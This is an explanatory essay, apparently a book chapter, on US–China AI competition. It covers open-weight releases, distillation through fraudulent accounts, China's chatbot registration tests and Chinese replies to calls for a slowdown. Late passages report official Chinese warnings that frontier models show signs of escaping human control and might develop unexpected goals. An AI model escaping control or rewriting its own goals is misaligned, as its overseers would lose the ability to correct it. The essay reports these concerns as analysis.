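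The defeat of the Gain AI Act in 2025 is evidence against the view that fear of China decides American policy on AI. The act's supporters had the most direct form of that argument, that an American company should not arm a rival, and they still lost to Nvidia. A year later they were close to winning, but by then Nvidia had lost its chief executive and stopped fighting them.

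## Open-weight releases and the loss of national leads

Export controls limit the chips Nvidia can sell to China, but no American law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights where anyone in China can download them. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the most advanced closed weights. The requirement exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped the plan that May. Each company therefore decides for itself whether to give away a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

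### Why a company gives its model away

A company can profit from free models if it sells something that people use with them. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres, and Meta earns money from advertising in apps that AI can improve. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists this among the reasons for supporting open models. Big companies want to "commoditize their complements", or make the products that go with their own as cheap as possible.

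Giving a model away can also cost a domestic leader more than it costs the giver. Suppose a leading company sells 100 units of AI work at $10 each, and each unit costs $4 to run, so it earns $600. A weaker competitor sells 10 units on the same terms and earns $60. The competitor then publishes its weights, so any data centre can offer its model, and the model's price falls to $5. If the model is good enough for 60 of the leader's 100 units, the leader has to match the $5 price for those, and its earnings fall to $300 (60 × $1 + 40 × $6). The competitor has given up at most $60, while the leader has lost $300 that could have helped pay for its next model.

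A leader that published its weights would mostly undercut itself, so followers have more reason to publish theirs. This fits the rankings reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), where the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on September 1 were closed and the next four were open.

Open weights also attract developers, who write tools for the model and adapt it to new uses at no cost to the company. Releasing open weights helps with recruiting too. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that people want to work on open systems that others will use widely. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made a similar point in an interview that July.

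A company that releases a model's weights can still earn some revenue from the model. Lambert notes that the licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's latest open model require businesses that sell access to these models to make a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million.

Companies hardly consider the foreign rival when they make these calculations. In the earlier example of American companies A and B, A was two months ahead of B and ten months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If B publishes its weights to hurt A, every Chinese company gets a model only two months behind the American frontier. The American lead in models that people can use falls from ten months to two, although B was only trying to improve its position at home. The lead in models that each country can build shrinks less, because the weights don't include the data, chips or experience that produced them.

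### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights online about a week later. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed most commercial use. Llama 2 was much weaker than the closed models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives it a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

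Zuckerberg explained the strategy in a letter published with Llama 3.1. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so releasing them cost it little, and it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform as it had depended on Apple's. He also argued that closing American models would mainly handicap the United States and its allies, since Chinese spies could steal the models anyway.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a small version of Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's licence banned military use, and the company said the project was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights. Days later, Meta made an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

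The report is good evidence that a licence can't keep a model from a foreign army, but weak evidence that Llama made the Chinese army stronger. The researchers had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters didn't establish that any unit used it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of V2, a Chinese alternative to Llama, in May 2024, the month before the paper appeared.

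### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1, on January 20, 2025. Anyone could use, change or sell it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output from its own servers, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $589 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Nvidia's sales kept growing, so investors were wrong about chip demand for at least the next two years.

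R1 also changed what American companies and officials thought about open models. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. A few weeks earlier, the White House had said in its AI Action Plan that the government should encourage open models built in the United States. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, but these bans mostly addressed the risk of sending data to China, not Americans running the weights.

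Before DeepSeek released R1, people mainly worried that American open models would help China. Afterwards, American officials wanted more of these models because Chinese developers were winning over users.

### What a rival can copy

R1 shows three different ways for an ability to spread.

One way an open-weight release can reduce a country's lead is by giving others the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model, study it and train it further, but can't easily make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data.

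Published methods can help a rival build its own model. DeepSeek described in its paper how it rewarded a model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent with almost no human examples of reasoning. OpenAI had kept most of its method secret, so DeepSeek's paper helped American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

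The third is distillation, which works even on a closed model because the copier needs only its answers. DeepSeek compared two ways of training a smaller model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 percent on AIME after training by trial and error, and 72.6 percent after training on R1's answers, for which DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into two versions of Llama, so American developers could download an American model with reasoning skills learned from a Chinese one.

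Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and disguising where its requests came from. OpenAI had first accused DeepSeek in January 2025. Its accusations were less specific than Anthropic's and are therefore harder to assess.

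Moonshot's total is about four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, which is large enough to matter but too small to replace ordinary training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which it trained Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale could improve a capable model's reasoning or tool use, but a company would have to build that model first.

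In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. It also claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, so distilling it could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that K3's success owed much to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

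American companies disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Zuckerberg argues that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", and that the United States can't lead if it restricts this (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). OpenAI relies on a similar principle when it asks to train on copyrighted books and articles. The strongest complaint against the Chinese companies is therefore about fake accounts and broken contracts, not about learning from another model.

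### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A model that gets better at writing and repairing software also gets better at breaking it, and a developer can't remove that ability by deleting texts about hacking.

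People who download the weights can also train the model on their own hacking material to restore some of what Moonshot removed. They would need a lot of computing power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. A well-funded criminal group could rent that much computing power, though most individual hackers probably wouldn't.

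Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model as fears grew about AI-powered hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). American officials had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions three months earlier, so Moonshot may also have wanted to protect its foreign business. Either way, a Chinese company accepted a slightly weaker model in exchange for greater safety while competing with both Chinese and American developers.

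### How far behind open models are

Raschka calculated how far each of these models was behind the best closed model when its weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

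By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. R1's lag on this measure was 130 days, exactly the time since OpenAI had released a preview of o1, and surprisingly long for a model that caused such alarm. *How far behind are open models?* uses different benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. R1's price and openness probably frightened investors more than its place in the rankings did.

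Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's estimates don't show the gap narrowing.

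The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A joint American and British government test of Kimi K3 showed a similar gap of about six months, according to a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Chinese developers lead American ones in the adoption of open-weight models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American models for just under 16 percent. Stanford researchers found a much larger lead among derivatives, which are models adapted from other models. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. These figures are more than a year old, and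 automated systems make many of the downloads, so they are only a rough guide to how many people use Chinese AI.

### Meta closes its best models

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights and gave developer access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model more closed than its competitors' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions.

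Meta returned to open weights that August with Muse Glimmer, a set of small models that can run on a personal computer. A larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

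This is roughly what the pricing example predicts. The more a company hopes to earn from its best model, the more it loses by giving that model away, but it can still hurt competitors by releasing its second-best. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. If American companies publish only their weaker models, they will give less away to China, but they may leave more of the market for downloadable models to Chinese companies.

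### The fight over Chinese models in Washington

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived plans to restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) listed measures that officials had considered the year before:

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist;
- issuing a security warning about their models;
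- making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches;
- using rules on supply chains against them.

Officials who opposed heavy regulation had killed all four ideas, but some of them had since left the White House.

OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would use the government to lock in their lead. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

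Opponents of a ban also appealed to American leadership. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, notes that open-source software supports most of the internet and the American military. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the campaign, and dozens of companies signed. OpenAI signed too, despite its reported lobbying. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse. Zuckerberg then argued that American restrictions benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). He had made much the same argument about facial recognition in 2018.

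Both sides of the dispute could use competition with China as an argument because Chinese open models affect American companies differently. These models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but give Nvidia and the cloud companies another product that runs on their equipment. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

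Amodei denied wanting protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him as saying that a ban on Chinese models in the United States would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. Anthropic says governments should keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This doesn't directly contradict the Times, because a company can oppose a general ban and still lobby for narrower limits. All three measures would also help Anthropic compete with Moonshot.

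The White House settled on supporting open weights and ordinary distillation while treating covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, and the administration then put the broader restrictions aside. Industry pressure seems to have mattered, since the retreat followed an outcry from Silicon Valley. Diplomacy was probably another reason. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and TechRadar reported that the White House had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions.

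### Can one country restrict open models alone?

A country can restrict its own companies' releases or its citizens' use of foreign models, and the two policies would have very different effects.

An American ban on publishing weights would keep little from China today, because Chinese developers already have a better open model than any American developer has released. A ban would matter if a company wanted to publish a model close to Claude Fable 5.2, because the release would erase most of the American lead in usable models and nobody could recall it. But the companies with such models already keep them closed for commercial reasons.

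Tom's Hardware noted that a ban on using Chinese models would be hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded them. The ban would work better against large American companies and cloud providers, but they are the users least likely to commit crimes, so it would reduce competition much more than it reduced misuse.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle course, requiring every model to pass safety tests before companies could sell it in the United States. The government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. A company like Moonshot that wants American customers would have a reason to fix any problems found in testing. But the rule couldn't control what happened to the weights elsewhere.

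Supporters of open release argue that open models spread a country's technology and standards whether or not that country is ahead. The figures on derivatives suggest that this is happening for China, but the benefit may not last. Switching models is often much easier than rewriting software for a different chip, so a country that wins developers with a free model can quickly lose them to a better one.

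The other reply is that open weights spread power. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argues against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. Open weights make it harder for two or three companies to set prices or decide who may use AI. They do less to spread power if only large organisations can afford to run the best open models, or if companies such as Meta keep their strongest models closed.

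If China keeps publishing weights, the United States can only gain time by keeping its own closed. In hacking, the delay is currently about six or seven months, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an open model of similar ability. Amodei fears that biology will be different, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to develop. If he is right, half a year would be far too short, and only an agreement that also covered Chinese developers could prevent the release of open models that could help with such an attack.

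## China's competing AI companies and the state that regulates them

Chinese AI companies are closer to one another than to the American frontier. On Epoch AI's scores from August 2026, Moonshot was 4.4 months behind Anthropic, about three weeks ahead of Alibaba, and just under two months ahead of DeepSeek. Since 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to register a chatbot before they offer it to the public. China is therefore the clearest case of one set of rules covering a whole domestic race while the international race continues.

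### A crowded race at home

Bloomberg Intelligence counted nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Far fewer companies compete at the frontier. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu fund AI from their large internet businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have relied on outside investors.

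DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024 by charging 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for a million tokens of input to its V2 model. Within weeks, ByteDance was charging 0.8 yuan. Alibaba cut the price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two models free the same day. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, later said he hadn't meant to start a price war and had only set a price slightly above cost. A company with a profitable shopping or advertising business can sell below cost for years, but a start-up usually can't. One start-up, 01.AI, had stopped training very large models by early 2025.

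Chinese AI companies competed for consumers with giveaways before the Lunar New Year in 2026. Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan (more than $400 million) to promote its Qwen app, Tencent promised 1 billion and Baidu 500 million. Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, blocked links to Alibaba's offer.

Chinese AI companies also time their releases against each other. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Alibaba followed nine days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, with a model it said was better than DeepSeek's V3. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, but less than a month after R1 came out, Baidu promised to publish the weights of its next model.

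Chinese AI companies fight over staff much as those in California do. Chinese media reported that Xiaomi's founder had offered the DeepSeek researcher Luo Fuli 10 million yuan a year, and she later joined Xiaomi. Alibaba reportedly took a leading Qwen engineer to arbitration over a move to ByteDance.

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. *Hong Kong is the hub for China's AI IPOs* (Wong and Chan, 2026) describes the city as the centre for such listings. Together the two companies raised about $1.2 billion, less than 1 percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October. Z.ai had lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million.

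China's local governments compete for AI companies as they once did for car factories, and the American race mostly lacks this kind of competition. In March 2025, investment funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all put money into Z.ai, which is based in Beijing. A developer that loses one city's support may therefore find another city willing to fund it.

### The campaign against "involution"

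Chinese officials use the word *neijuan*, or "involution", for excessive competition in which companies work harder and cut prices without any of them getting ahead. The Communist Party's leadership began warning against it in July 2024, mostly with cars, solar panels and food delivery in mind. A year later, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. State planners then promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI.

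An amended competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, but it doesn't stop Alibaba from giving away its own model. During the giveaways of February 2026, the market regulator summoned seven platform businesses, including ones run by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and told them to avoid "involution", or self-defeating competition.

The government has reason not to press harder. Cheap cars and solar panels have caused large losses, but cheap AI helps the "AI+" plan to put the technology into factories and laboratories. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that AI+ was China's biggest AI policy of recent years. Officials have therefore tried to reduce waste in the domestic race, such as duplicated data centres, but not to slow the development of models.

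### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

The main rules, which took effect on August 15, 2023, cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot could, the company must assess the service's safety and send the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials then test the model themselves before the CAC adds it to a public register. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a shorter local process.

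A technical standard that a government committee published in February 2024 sets the pass marks for the company's own tests:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96 percent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95 percent |
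| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5 percent |

The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A model should also answer some questions about China's history and political system, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The standard mentions that AI might one day deceive people or copy itself, but has no test for either.

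Approval was slow at first. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and that the process could take months. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time without learning exactly why. The CAC registered 238 services in 2024, bringing the total to 302, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025. Companies must also label AI-generated content, a requirement that Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists alongside testing before release.

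### When the state tightened and when it eased

In 2021, when China's economy was growing quickly, its government punished the country's largest technology companies. It was much gentler with AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and to retrain any model that produced banned content within three months. The final version, published in July, only asked them to take effective steps to improve their data. It also dropped the deadline and added an exemption for research.

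The government became stricter again after DeepSeek's success. In the first stage of a campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered ones. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, published that year by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, argues that Beijing tends to emphasise control when it feels technologically and economically confident, and growth when it doesn't.

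The timing fits the idea that fear of falling behind the United States weakened the 2023 rules. But China's economy was also struggling that year, which gave officials another reason to regulate companies less strictly, and they didn't publicly attribute the changes to American competition.

### Did the rules slow Chinese developers?

China's AI rules probably delayed some early launches. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after getting approval. During those five and a half months, Baidu could still train the model and let selected users try it. The rules don't limit how much compute a company uses or how capable its models become.

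Chinese developers also reduced their lag from an average of seven months to between four and five while the number of rules was growing. Nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without registration, but the chip shortage explains most of the remaining gap better than registration does.

The rules have clearly changed what the models write, but ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek and other companies have still built competitive models. An experiment by the American company Perplexity helps to explain why. In February 2025 Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China, and reported that the model's mathematical and reasoning scores hardly changed. If a developer can remove most of the censorship without affecting the model's other abilities, adding it probably didn't weaken them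 much either.

Registration favours Chinese companies over foreign ones, because under the 2024 standard anyone building a public service on another company's model is supposed to use a registered one. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the CAC had also held up a plan by Apple and Alibaba to bring Apple's AI features to iPhones in China. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so the rules aren't the only thing protecting its Chinese competitors.

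Among Chinese developers, the advantage seems small. Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public only thirteen days after Baidu did. The cost of testing also didn't stop the much smaller DeepSeek and Moonshot from reaching the front of the domestic race.

China has therefore shown that a government can impose the same checks on all its companies without the country falling behind its rivals. This is good evidence against the claim that any regulation makes a country lose the race. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a law that would slow training, since China hasn't tried one.

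### How people inside the companies describe the race

On September 13, 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run quickly on chips, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He considered working slowly or even sabotaging a training run, but concluded that other companies would carry on and his career would still end. He wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Irene Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

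Liu's reasoning applies the claim about companies to a single employee. He didn't say China would lose if he stopped, and the reasoning would work equally well if all the other developers were Chinese.

Liu's second reason for staying was that he fears a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he doesn't trust the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI to share it. He compared the prospect of Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down. Commenters on a viral post aren't a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and Liu works for one of Anthropic's competitors.

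Martin Chorzempa, an economist who spoke to Thompson, thinks that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most foreigners believe. The companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the Americans' solutions to safety problems. This saves them money but depends on the Americans finding and publishing those solutions. If American companies also count on a lead to give them time for safety work, a close Chinese follower makes it less likely that there will be solutions to borrow.

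Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, drew a different conclusion from China's lag in AI. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can "also feel the risks" that worry Americans. Xu also accepted the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if developers sped up.

Chinese developers are also working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes them as trying to close a gap with Anthropic. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Some expect a slower route than Americans do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, found that many Chinese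 scientists think human-level AI will need robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that China imagines a future suited to the factories it already has, and the United States one suited to its chips.

### Replies to the American call for a slower pace

In a September essay, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep powerful chips from China. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry responded to the second request by calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei is a chief executive, not an official. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

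The state-owned Global Times then interviewed Chinese analysts who doubted Amodei's motives. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they argued that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted only its competitors to.

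*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also attributed a domestic motive to the executives. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that tests and audits would burden small companies more than established ones. The newspaper also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of regulation, who had called the plan "a regulatory capture". The same criticism applies to China, where companies must pass government tests before launching a chatbot.

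The criticism of Amodei's plan has some merit. He asked for both a slower race and a longer American lead in the same essay, so a Chinese official could reasonably see the first request as a means to the second. But the analysts mostly discussed why Americans might want a slowdown and said little about whether the danger was real.

Chinese experts gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, after Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another". *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) both summarise the South China Morning Post's report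 on the debate.

Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, which could include much of what worries Amodei about self-improving AI. Gong Ke, who runs a government-linked institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reports.

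Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, raised a problem with Gao's approach. Developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. So a rule against systems that rewrite their own goals works only if somebody can recognise such a system before it does harm.

### Signs of official concern

Chinese policymakers generally consider AI powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But they had been writing about loss of control for two years before Amodei's essay. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the subject to a 2024 government safety framework and its 2025 revision, which warned that AI could escape human control. Thorbecke quotes the third version, from September 2026, which describes a "self-accelerating trend"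 in AI and discusses whether it could exceed human control.

According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security in an essay published on September 13, the day after Amodei's. The newspaper's columnist thought Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart.

The strongest warning came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

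Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs reports that some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for anyone to slow down. It argues that no country can manage these risks alone, then accuses "individual countries" of destroying trust with unilateral export controls. Chinese officials could cite it equally well to support an agreement with the United States or to blame Washington for the lack of one.

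Chinese media will also print an explicit call to slow down if it applies to both countries. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), the Shanghai news site The Paper interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect. Miailhe said the race had to slow and that China and the United States would have to agree on what not to do, because otherwise no country would have much reason to slow down alone. A website of the state-run China Youth Daily republished the interview.

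China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Kanchwala. On November 3, the state planning agency promised quicker legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

On October 16, the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds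 that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The exemption protects the main way Chinese AI spreads abroad. Global Times, citing Hugging Face, reports that Chinese models account for 41 percent of the site's downloads, and *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes cheap, open-weight models as the shared strategy of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. But if a new model needs even a simplified licence, officials could delay an open release they consider dangerous or too valuable to give away.

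### Is there an "America argument" in China?

Some Chinese executives argue for pressing ahead with AI. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said in March 2023 that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger, the same month his company showed its own chatbot. Xu similarly suggested that Chinese developers speed up. Both men's companies would gain from lighter limits on AI.

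The argument that safety rules would let the rival country win is much less visible in China than in the United States. The Chinese replies of 2026 mostly used rivalry with the United States to reject a foreign proposal, not to argue for removing China's own rules. In the published accounts of the forum, neither Gao nor Gong said that safety rules would let America win, and Gong asked for a new safety rule. In Washington, companies and their allies have cited competition with China to oppose state audits and accident reporting.

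Part of the difference may be that Chinese lobbying is hard to see. An American company has to persuade legislators and voters, so it publishes letters and buys advertisements. A Chinese company can complain privately to a ministry and has little to gain from attacking its regulator in public. The softening of the 2023 draft shows that officials respond to complaints, but it isn't clear from the published record whether companies won those changes by mentioning the United States.

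Because China is behind, a Chinese official can say that a slowdown would make its second place permanent, which is close to what the Global Times analysts accused Amodei of wanting, while an American politician can say that rules would throw away a lead. Each country's refusal to slow down then helps opponents of a slowdown in the other. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and Americans who agree with Johnson can now quote Gao's remark in Hong Kong.

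## Proposals to merge American developers into one national project

China's government regulates its AI companies but leaves them to compete. The most direct way to end a domestic race would be to combine the companies or put them under one authority. Several Americans have proposed or predicted this for the United States. Their main aim is to beat China, and they see ending the domestic race as a way to do it.

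### What a national project might look like

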